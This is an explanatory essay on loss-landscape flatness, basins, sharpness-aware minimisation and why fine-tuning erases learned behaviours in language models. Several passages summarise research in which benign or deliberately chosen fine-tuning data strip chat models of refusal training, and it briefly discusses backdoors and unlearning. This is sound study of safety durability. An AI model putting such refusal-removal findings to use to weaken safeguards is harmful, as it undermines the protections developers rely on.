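# Loss landscape flatness and how easily fine-tuning undoes learned behaviour

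## Fine-tuning, flatness and basins: the ideas needed

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained. Companies use it to adapt a general language model to their own work, but it often weakens or erases behaviour learned earlier, even when the new data are unrelated to that behaviour. One proposed explanation is that some behaviours are more sensitive than others to changes in the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. If small changes to the parameters hardly affect a behaviour, it ought to survive later training that changes them. Researchers describe this insensitivity geometrically, as the flatness of the "loss landscape" around the network or the width of the "basin" in which the network sits.

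Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about eight billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, and it declines when a user asks how to rob a bank. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained the model further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Nothing in Alpaca suggests that robbing banks is acceptable, but after this training the model answered the bank request with a numbered plan. When it was instead given the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, it still refused.

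The bank request was not an isolated case. The original model complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests in the test set. After training on Alpaca or either of two similar instruction collections, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the collection and the random seed. After training on GSM8K or medical exam questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Although the models refused less, their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones: a simple classifier that Cao and colleagues had fitted to each original model's activations could tell them apart in every fine-tuned version.

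### Weights, loss and training

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A list of eight billion weights is a point in a space of eight billion dimensions, and training moves that point. A loss measures how badly the network does on some data. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a text. If the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat.

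Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly downhill. The learning rate controls how far they move. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. Cao and colleagues used batches of eight, so their 1,600 examples made 200 steps.

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. The result is a base model. Developers then train it on example conversations and human preferences to make a chat model, and it learns to refuse requests at this stage. A customer's fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. The displacement, written Δ, is the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. It can be small even when every weight array changes. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists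 Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that all 291 weight arrays had changed, although the typical change was only about 4.5% of the weights' own size.

Many people fine-tune with low-rank adapters, or LoRA, because it's cheap. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only the thin ones. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million entries. With rank 16, the setting that Cao and colleagues used, the thin matrices have 131,072 entries between them, less than 1% as many. The displacement can then point only in directions that such a product can express. This restriction didn't save refusal in the Alpaca case, though full fine-tuning on the same kind of data did more damage: harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B reached 54% to 84%. (The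 learning rates differed, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)

The fine-tuning loss is the loss that later training minimises, such as the loss on Alpaca answers. The behaviour loss is a separate loss that is low when the model shows a previously learned behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Gradient descent on Alpaca never computes the behaviour loss, so nothing in the procedure keeps it low. Forgetting is the rise in an earlier loss, or the drop in an earlier score, that later training causes. The amount of forgetting from a given change in the weights depends on the shape of the behaviour loss around the starting weights.

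### Flat, sharp, and in which direction

In a network with a single weight w and loss L(w) = ½aw², the best weight is 0, and a is the second derivative of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. If a = 1, the parabola is flat, and moving w from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.005. If a = 100, the parabola is sharp, and the same move raises the loss to 0.5. The loss stays below 0.02 while w is within 0.2 of 0 on the flat parabola, but only within 0.02 on the sharp one.

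With many weights the second derivative becomes a matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The matrix has principal directions (eigenvectors), and the curvature along each of them is an eigenvalue. For any other direction u, the directional curvature is

κ(u) = uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, put the fine-tuning displacement Δ in the place of u, which gives the curvature that a particular round of fine-tuning actually meets.

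Researchers usually don't know Δ in advance, so they use summaries of the curvature instead. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the worst direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over random directions. These summaries can differ greatly. If a network has a thousand weights, with curvature 100 along one principal direction and 0.01 along each of the other 999, the worst-direction curvature is 100 and the average is about 0.11. Researchers would judge this network flat if they added random noise to its weights, but sharp if they searched for the most damaging direction.

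Real networks have this lopsided shape. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) sampled the loss around sharp solutions and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole, and was fairly flat in most other directions. Calling a model "flat" is therefore not very informative without specifying which loss and which directions.

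Computing the Hessian of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use the Fisher matrix instead. It measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small weight changes. It is defined as F = E[ggᵀ], where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an output sampled from the model, and the average is over inputs and samples. For a small weight change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When the model's probabilities match the data, F equals the Hessian of the usual language-model loss. In general the two differ, because the Fisher matrix is computed without the correct answers, so it measures how much the outputs change but not whether they get better or worse.

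### Three meanings of "basin"

Some authors say that a model is in a "wide minimum" or "wide basin" when the Hessian at its trained weights has small eigenvalues, meaning that the loss has low curvature at that point. The Hessian describes curvature only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of those weights, so the loss can still climb steeply a short distance away.

Others use "basin" to mean a region within which a benchmark score stays unchanged. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, which examines how far weights can move before a model's answers go wrong. They found flat-floored basins with benchmarks that score each answer 1 or 0, but a smooth, continuous surface with benchmarks that use likelihood. The type of score affects the shape because a 1-or-0 score can stay the same while the loss changes. For example,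 if a change to the weights lowers the probability a model gives the right answer from 95% to 60%, its loss on that answer rises from 0.05 to 0.51 nats, but its score is still 1.

The remaining usage of "basin" concerns paths between solutions. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is the input itself, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Any pair of weights with product 1 has zero loss, such as (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). The straight line between these points passes through (5.05, 5.05), where the loss is about 300. But the curve w₁w₂ = 1 also joins them, and the loss is zero everywhere along it.

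Something similar happens in real networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. Halfway along the straight line between two such networks, the error rate could reach 90% on a ten-class task, which is no better than guessing. Along a path with a single bend between the same two networks, the error stayed almost constant. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since built low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match pictures with captions. They link such paths to the Fisher matrix, which near a well-trained solution can have directions in which changing the weights doesn't change the outputs.

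If bent paths join almost any two good networks, then having such a path is a weak condition for two networks to share a basin. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, criticise the literature's loose use of "basin" and require that, for most pairs of points in a basin, the straight line between them also lies in the basin. By this test, two image models they fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights shared a basin, but two they trained from random weights did not, even when both started from the same random weights.

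Fine-tuned language models also mostly stay in the basin of the pretrained model. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the typical case. Wang measured the loss along the straight line between the chat and base versions of several models and found no rise in four of them, including Llama-3.1-8B. The loss did rise by about 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B, and by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for two Qwen2.5 models that had gone through heavy further pretraining on code or mathematics. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that the barrier between LoRA-tuned models grows with training time but stays below 0.35 even for badly overfitted ones, and attributes the low barrier to the low-rank restriction.

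Two models can share a basin for ordinary text while one has a behaviour that the other lacks. Wang measured the loss on Wikipedia text, and by that measure a barrier-free line joins Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had refusal training, to its base model, which has not. In studying how durable a behaviour is, it is more useful to define a basin as a region of weights around a model within which a stated loss or score stays nearly unchanged. The most important part of this definition is which loss or score is used.

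### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss and takes whatever curvature comes with them. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the loss L(w) with the highest loss within a distance ρ of w:

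L_SAM(w) = max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Both parabolas above have zero loss at w = 0, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. With ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues found to be a solid default, the highest loss within ρ of that point is 0.00125 on the flat parabola and 0.125 on the sharp one.

Finding the true worst point at every step would cost too much, so SAM estimates it. Each update has two parts:

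1. Compute the gradient at the current weights w and move uphill along it by a distance ρ, to the point w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖. To a first approximation this is the worst point nearby.
2. Compute the gradient again at that uphill point. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step from there, using the new gradient.

Each SAM update needs two gradient computations, so training takes roughly twice as much compute. According to theory that Watts and colleagues cite, SAM with a batch of one example lowers the trace, which reflects the average curvature across directions, while SAM on the full dataset lowers λmax. Watts and colleagues used small batches and expected mainly the trace to fall. SAM flattens the loss it trains on, which in their case was the pretraining loss. That may not make a refusal behaviour trained later any harder to undo.

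Foret and colleagues wanted image classifiers that made fewer mistakes on new pictures, and were not interested in durability. Their method cut one network's error from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred classes.

### Where the idea came from

Interest in flatness began with generalisation, meaning how well a network does on data it has not seen. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with roughly constant error, and used information theory to argue in its favour. Weights in a flat minimum can be specified with fewer digits than weights in a sharp one, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, and networks with simpler descriptions should generalise better.

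Keskar and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks. They trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches of a tenth of the training data. Both versions of each network fitted the training data well, but the large-batch version always did worse on test data. For one image classifier, test accuracy was 80.0% with small batches and 77.3% with large ones. The paper's sharpness score, which is the largest relative rise in loss within a small box around the solution, was about 29 for the small-batch version and 707 for the large-batch one. The link between sharpness and test accuracy is a correlation, since batch size affects more than curvature.

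Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues soon raised a serious objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). They pointed out that one can rescale the weights of many networks without changing what the networks compute. In the two-weight network above, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), though the network computes the same function at both points. Dinh and colleagues proved that for networks with rectified linear units, a very common design, such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Generalisation depends only on the function, so raw curvature can't explain it. They also showed that the volume of the low-error region is infinite around every minimum of such a network, so the 1997 definition, read literally, makes all minima equally flat.

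That argument has never been fully settled. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds a strong overall case for favouring flat minima, but also describes synthetic tasks in which sharp and flat models both generalise perfectly. The objection applies differently to fine-tuning because gradient descent acts on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights can respond differently to the same further training. Their curvature may therefore matter, but comparing it between the two networks also requires comparing how far each one's weights move.

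The idea that flatness affects forgetting as well as generalisation came from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network forgets less when it reaches a wider minimum on each task, because forgetting grows with the curvature of the old task's loss and with the square of the distance the weights move. They tested small networks on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Some networks were trained with settings thought to widen minima, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), small batches and a large learning rate that later decays. The forgetting score was 1.6 with these settings on both tasks, 19.4 with them on neither, 4.8 with them on the first task only and 12.5 with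 them on the second only. How a network learned the first task therefore affected forgetting more than how it learned the second.

The current claim about language models developed from this one and shares its weakness. The same settings also tend to keep weights small and limit how far they move, as Mirzadeh and colleagues noted. The reduced forgetting could therefore come from a flatter loss landscape around the weights, from the shorter move, or from both.

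### Two questions about survival

In those digit experiments, the second task differed from the first but wasn't designed to erase what the network had learned. People who fine-tune chat models sometimes do intend to erase a learned behaviour. We should therefore ask both whether a behaviour survives training on something else and whether it survives training aimed at removing it.

Benign fine-tuning is training on data unrelated to the learned behaviour. For refusal, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines it as training on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. The Alpaca run described at the start was benign in this sense. The term describes the data and the intent, not the outcome, which varies from model to model. Fine-tuning on GSM8K left the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B intact but weakened those of OLMo-2-13B in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. *Fine-Tuning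 Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on GSM8K compromised the safety of Llama-2-7b-chat.

Reversal training uses data that someone has chosen in order to remove or reverse a learned behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) stripped GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, of its refusals with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Chen and colleagues report that its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca also weakened refusals, but by less. They also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that trained a model to put obedience first, and the model then fulfilled almost any harmful instruction. A content filter might pass these examples, but training on them is still reversal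 training because the researchers chose them for their effect on refusal.

In benign fine-tuning, an unrelated loss determines the direction of Δ, which may or may not overlap with the steep directions of the behaviour loss. In reversal training, the fine-tuning loss falls as the behaviour loss rises, so gradient descent moves the weights in directions that change the behaviour quickly. Whoever runs the training can also continue until the behaviour is gone. Low average curvature might therefore help a good deal in the benign case and hardly at all against reversal, so the two cases need separate evidence.

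Developers do not want every learned behaviour to survive reversal training. They want to keep refusal and the effects of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose some knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Reversal training after unlearning means teaching that knowledge back. But developers want to remove a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger phrase sets off. In that case the defender runs the reversal training, and flat surroundings would make the backdoor harder to remove, if they protect behaviour at all.

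## The basic argument: how far the weights can move before a behaviour is lost

The case for flatness starts from a standard approximation in calculus. Let w be the weights of a trained model, L the behaviour loss and Δ the displacement that fine-tuning produces. For a small Δ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the behaviour loss at w and H is its Hessian. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out. The last term equals ½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ is the directional curvature of the behaviour loss along Δ. The forgetting is therefore

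L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ

Doubling the curvature doubles the forgetting, and doubling the distance the weights move quadruples it. Watts and colleagues use this formula to reason about how much pretrained ability a model loses in fine-tuning. The formula doesn't depend on what caused the displacement, so it applies equally to a single training step, a short fine-tuning run or the rounding of weights to save memory. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) relies on this to compare ordinary gradient training with methods that estimate slopes by trying out small changes to the weights.

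The argument requires the weights to be near a minimum of the behaviour loss. Watts and colleagues think this is reasonable for the pretraining loss, which developers minimise over a very long run. It is less certain for refusal, because developers train refusal alongside helpfulness and the final weights may be a compromise between the two. Away from a minimum, the slope of the loss can matter more than its curvature. For example, if both are 0.1 along Δ, a displacement of length 1 raises the loss by 0.1 through the slope and 0.05 through the curvature. The loss could also slope downward along Δ, in which case fine-tuning would at first strengthen the behaviour.

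Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive a version for skills such as refusal, using the Fisher matrix F instead of the Hessian. They assume that the original model gives the ideal probabilities for every answer the skill calls for. Forgetting then equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to prompts that test the skill. For small displacements Δ, this divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. They acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, but say their main results hold under weaker conditions.

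The approximation also holds only if the displacement is small enough. Watts and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with 60 million parameters on computer code and comparing the predicted pretraining loss with the actual loss. The formula usually overestimated the loss, so it gave a rough upper limit on forgetting in these models. The overestimate was small when the fine-tuning learning rate was low, and it grew with the learning rate and with the amount of text used in pretraining. The test covered only the pretraining loss, and the loss for refusal could have a different shape.

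### The distance and time to the edge of a basin

Suppose a model loses a behaviour once the behaviour loss has risen by some amount τ. Setting ½r²κ equal to τ gives the distance at which this happens:

r = √(2τ/κ)

With τ = 0.2, the behaviour survives up to a distance of 2 if the curvature is 0.1, and up to 0.2 if the curvature is 10. Because of the square root, a basin with a hundredth of the curvature is only ten times as wide.

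How soon fine-tuning covers that distance depends on the new task. Take a model with a single weight x, which starts at 0, and a behaviour loss of ½κx². Let the fine-tuning loss be ½(x − d)², so that the new task has its best solution at x = d. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves the weight along

x(t) = d(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

where the time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weight reaches the edge of the basin at t = −ln(1 − r/d) if d is larger than r, and never reaches it otherwise.

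| Best weight for the new task (d) | Curvature of the behaviour loss (κ) | Edge of the basin (r) | Time of exit | Final rise in the behaviour loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 2 | never | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 11.25 |

With d = 3, the model loses the behaviour in both basins. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 110 steps in the wide basin and 7 in the narrow one. With d = 1.5, the weight stays in the wide basin however long training continues. A wider basin therefore delays the loss of a behaviour, but prevents it only when the new task can be solved inside the basin.

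A delay may be enough for a developer, since most people stop fine-tuning long before the weights converge. Someone who stopped at t = 0.5 in the d = 3 case would already have reduced the fine-tuning loss by 63%, and the behaviour in the wide basin would be intact. Someone determined to remove the behaviour would only have to train for longer.

Large networks have many weights, and usually many solutions to each task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) argues from this that a new task probably has a solution close to the old task's solution. Fine-tuning may not find it, though. For example, a model might have two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, with a behaviour loss of 5x² and a fine-tuning loss of ½(x + y − 3)². At (0, 3), the fine-tuning loss is 0 and the behaviour loss is still 0, because it does not depend on y. But the fine-tuning loss has the same slope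 in x as in y, so gradient descent moves both weights equally and ends at (1.5, 1.5), where the behaviour loss is 11.25.

### Why the basin does not pull the weights back

In fine-tuning, only the slope of the fine-tuning loss moves the weights. Once a developer stops training on the behaviour loss, its slope has no effect, so it can't pull the weights back to the bottom of the basin. The word "basin" is most misleading on this point, because it suggests a ball in a bowl, which gravity pulls back to the bottom after a push.

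The equation for x(t) above doesn't contain κ, so at any given moment the weight is in the same place whether the basin is wide or narrow. The steep walls of the narrow basin don't slow it down, but they make the same displacement more damaging. Many optimisers include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, but this pulls the weights towards zero and not towards their earlier values.

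Developers who want a pull towards the old behaviour have to add one. The simplest way is replay, which mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training data and so adds the behaviour loss back into training. In the two-weight example, adding any positive multiple of the behaviour loss makes (0, 3) the only minimum, and gradient descent then reaches the solution that doesn't increase the behaviour loss.

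Replay can even reverse the advantage of a wide basin. In the one-weight example with d = 3, suppose the developer adds the behaviour loss to the fine-tuning loss with a weight of 2. Training then settles at x = 3/(1 + 2κ). In the wide basin this is 2.5, where the behaviour loss has risen by 0.31 and the model loses the behaviour. In the narrow basin it is 0.14, where the loss has risen by only 0.10 and the model keeps the behaviour. High curvature now helps because training includes the behaviour loss, and a steeper loss produces a stronger gradient. Real tasks rarely conflict as directly as these two, but the argument for flatness applies to fine-tuning that leaves out the old behaviour and can fail when training includes it.

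Another way to add a pull is to penalise movement away from the old weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* introduced one such method, elastic weight consolidation, and compares the penalty to "a spring anchoring the parameters to the previous solution". The spring is stiffer for parameters that matter more to the old task, as estimated by the Fisher matrix. Such a penalty can work together with flatness. Watts and colleagues found that elastic weight consolidation balanced learning and forgetting better when they had pretrained the models with SAM rather than in the usual way.

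A penalty can also hold the model near its old outputs. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to maths problems and added a small penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The effect of such a penalty depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. Springer and colleagues stress that whether a skill is preserved depends on how far the model's answers have moved on that skill's own prompts. A penalty computed on maths problems does not directly pull the model towards its old answers to harmful requests.

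### Average curvature and the worst direction

Since Δ is unknown before fine-tuning, Mirzadeh and colleagues put the worst-direction curvature, λmax, into the formula, which gives an upper bound:

forgetting ≤ ½λmax‖Δ‖²

The two sides of the bound are equal when the displacement points exactly along the sharpest direction. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the bound correlated strongly with measured forgetting across networks that all reached roughly 90% accuracy on the second task.

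*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models, estimating λmax from 50 training examples per task. Training on two of the three safety tasks (social bias and toxic language) ended in markedly sharper minima than training on general capabilities. Tasks that ended in wider minima were forgotten less in later training, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. However, the tasks also differed in subject and format, so this correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the curvature.

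The bound can be very loose in a large network because, as Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out, a random displacement in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the sharpest one. The trace, which is the sum of all the curvatures, should therefore predict forgetting better than λmax does. Springer and colleagues make this precise by proving that, in a model with n weights, a random step of length η raises the loss on a skill by η²Tr(F)/(2n) on average, which is half the squared step length times the average curvature.

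Consider a model with a million weights whose behaviour loss has a curvature of 100 along ten principal directions and zero along all the others. The trace is 1,000, so the average curvature is 0.001. A random step of length 1 raises the behaviour loss by 0.0005 on average, while a step of length 1 along a sharp direction raises it by 50. With τ = 0.2, the behaviour survives random steps up to a typical length of about 20, but survives steps along a sharp direction only up to a length of 0.063.

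Another model might have a curvature of 0.001 in all million directions. Random noise raises the loss of both models by the same amount on average, but no step of length 1 raises this one's loss by more than 0.0005. Average flatness is therefore a very poor guide to the worst direction.

Fine-tuning displacements are not random, and even a slight alignment with the sharp directions makes them much more harmful. Suppose 1% of a displacement's squared length lies in the ten sharp directions. The displacement is still nearly perpendicular to them, at about 84 degrees, but the curvature along it is 1. A step of length 1 therefore raises the loss by 0.5, a thousand times the average for a random step of the same length.

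Springer and colleagues expect this lean for refusal. They cite earlier work in which removing a chosen 3% of a model's weights made its safety training collapse, which suggests that safety depends on a small set of directions. They also argue that the path of fine-tuning can bend towards those directions even when its first steps avoid them.

The average curvature is an even worse guide for reversal training. A simple model of this training is gradient ascent on the behaviour loss, in which the displacement along a principal direction with curvature λ grows in proportion to e^(λt). It therefore grows very fast in the sharp directions and not at all in the flat ones. In the million-weight example, if the initial displacement is random and has length 0.001, then by t = 0.1 more than 99.9% of its squared length lies in the ten sharp directions. The model has lost the behaviour by then, even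 though the other 999,990 directions are flat. A developer who wants a behaviour to resist reversal has to lower the largest curvatures, and lowering the average may not do this.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection to explanations of generalisation seems to undermine the exit distance too. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by two weights, now called a and b, the behaviour loss is ½(ab − 1)². Wherever ab = 1, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are b² and a², so its trace is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

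The other eigenvalue is zero at both points, so the trace equals the curvature in the worst direction. With τ = 0.2, the exit distance in that direction is 0.45 at (1, 1) and 0.063 at (10, 0.1). A developer could therefore make a model look much flatter or sharper without changing any of its outputs.

Language models have this freedom too. In an attention head, which moves information between words, one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse without changing the head's contribution (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, 2025). But rescaling can't create or remove every difference in curvature. When the largest and smallest curvatures both come from the same layer, rescaling that layer multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change (*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, 2026).

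For durability the objection has a reply, because further training acts on the weights themselves. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the Hessian. To see what this does to durability, let the fine-tuning loss be ½(ab − 3)². One small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the product ab by about

η(3 − ab)(a² + b²)

The trace appears in this expression, so the output changes 50 times as fast at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). With τ = 0.2, the model loses the behaviour when ab passes 1.63. Gradient flow reaches this threshold at t ≈ 0.145 from (1, 1) and at t ≈ 0.004 from (10, 0.1). The sharper network, at (10, 0.1), therefore loses the behaviour sooner, and a developer could make the behaviour last longer by rescaling the network to (1, 1).

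The reply is limited because both losses here depend only on the product ab, so when the two networks have learned the new task equally well, they have also forgotten the same amount. The sharper network forgets faster only because it learns faster, and a lower learning rate would remove most of the difference. Larger networks can differ in what they forget as well as how fast, but a fair test still has to compare forgetting between networks that have learned the new task equally well. Watts and colleagues do this by matching the fine-tuning loss.

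### Curvature in the optimiser's coordinates

The reply works because plain gradient descent moves in the same coordinates we used to measure the curvature. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives a general way to handle other cases. Any measure of flatness depends on a metric, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change in the weights. Most authors use ordinary distance without saying so. If a matrix G represents the metric, one should measure flatness with the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, which stay the same under a change of coordinates as long as one converts G along with H.

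Kristiadi and colleagues do not say which metric is right, but they write gradient descent in a general form in which the weights follow −G⁻¹∇L, where G is the metric. This suggests taking G from the optimiser used for fine-tuning. For plain gradient descent, G is the identity matrix and the curvature is the ordinary one. Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work the case of moving between different weights that compute the same function, as in the ab example.

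Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which is a measure of that weight's typical gradient size. If D is the diagonal matrix of these sizes, the relevant curvatures are the eigenvalues of D⁻¹H, or equivalently of D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2).

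Measurements during training support this choice. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that when Adam trains on the whole dataset at every step, the largest rescaled curvature rises until it levels off near 38 divided by the learning rate, the value above which Adam's steps become unstable under its usual settings. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, found that the largest rescaled curvature can stay well above this threshold while the curvature along Adam's own direction of movement stays close to it. So even after rescaling, the direction of highest curvature can differ from the direction that training takes. Both papers studied the loss that Adam was minimising. For durability, H has to come from the behaviour loss and D from the fine-tuning gradients, and neither paper measured that combination.

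In the ab example, Adam reduces the effect of rescaling but doesn't remove it. At first it moves every weight by about the learning rate η, regardless of gradient size, so the product ab changes by about η(a + b). That is 2η at (1, 1) and 10.1η at (10, 0.1). The product therefore changes about 5 times as much in the second network as in the first, compared with 50 times as much under plain gradient descent. An optimiser would have to divide each weight's gradient by the square of its size to remove the difference completely.

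Under Adam, then, no single curvature determines a released model's durability, because D depends on the fine-tuning data, which the developer who releases the model usually hasn't seen. Adam can also move weights that the new task hardly needs. Suppose the fine-tuning gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for a second, and the behaviour loss has a curvature of 100 along the second. By the time the first weight has moved by 0.1, plain gradient descent has moved the second by 0.001 and raised the behaviour loss by 0.00005, while Adam has moved the second by 0.1 and raised the behaviour loss by 0.5.

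In experiments, language models fine-tuned with Adam have forgotten less than those fine-tuned with plain gradient descent, the opposite of what this reasoning implies. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, and then fine-tuned them on maths, code or general instructions. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned with their pretraining optimiser forgot least, and those fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent forgot considerably more. AdamW also gave the best balance between learning and forgetting for Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW.

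Liu and colleagues explain this with the quadratic formula. For one layer, they approximate forgetting as half the average of ‖ΔWx‖², where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and x is the layer's input on pretraining text. Pretraining with AdamW made these inputs sparser than pretraining with Muon did, meaning that more of their size was in a few entries. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that updates from the same family of optimisers as the one used for pretraining then cause close to the least possible forgetting for a given amount of learning. My two-weight example left this out because it treated the curvature as fixed in advance, but the pretraining optimiser helps to shape it.

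A larger test by Zhao and colleagues gave a more mixed result. They pretrained models with 1.2 billion parameters using different mixtures of AdamW and Muon steps, and varied the mixture again in fine-tuning. Using the same mixture in both stages reduced forgetting of the pretraining text but did not improve benchmark scores. Flattening also doesn't substitute for matching optimisers. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), adding sharpness-aware steps to Muon fine-tuning reduced forgetting only moderately, and AdamW, the pretraining optimiser, still did better.

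In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, KL divergence from the original model tracked forgetting more closely than the learning rate or the total size of the weight changes did, although the differences between optimisers were mostly within the variation between random seeds. The quadratic formula gives a reason to expect this, because KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, which combines the distance the weights moved with the curvature along the way, while the size of the weight changes reflects only the distance.

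## The path and speed of fine-tuning

The quadratic formula compares the weights before and after fine-tuning but leaves out the path between them. The loss that fine-tuning minimises also has curvature, which limits how quickly the weights can move and can turn them towards sensitive directions that the first steps avoided.

### Why sharp losses slow training

On the parabola ½ax², a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weight x by 1 − ηa. With η = 1/a, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/a and 2/a, each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. Above 2/a, each step ends farther away and training diverges. A parabola with 100 times the curvature therefore needs a learning rate 100 times smaller.

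With one weight, the smaller learning rate doesn't slow fine-tuning, because the slope is larger by the same factor. Fine-tuning slows when the curvature differs between directions, because the sharpest direction limits the learning rate and the weights then move slowly along the flatter ones. For example, if the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, each step at a learning rate of 0.01 covers 1% of the remaining distance in the flatter direction, so covering 99% of the distance takes 459 steps. If the higher curvature were 10, the learning rate could be 0.1 and it would take 44 steps.

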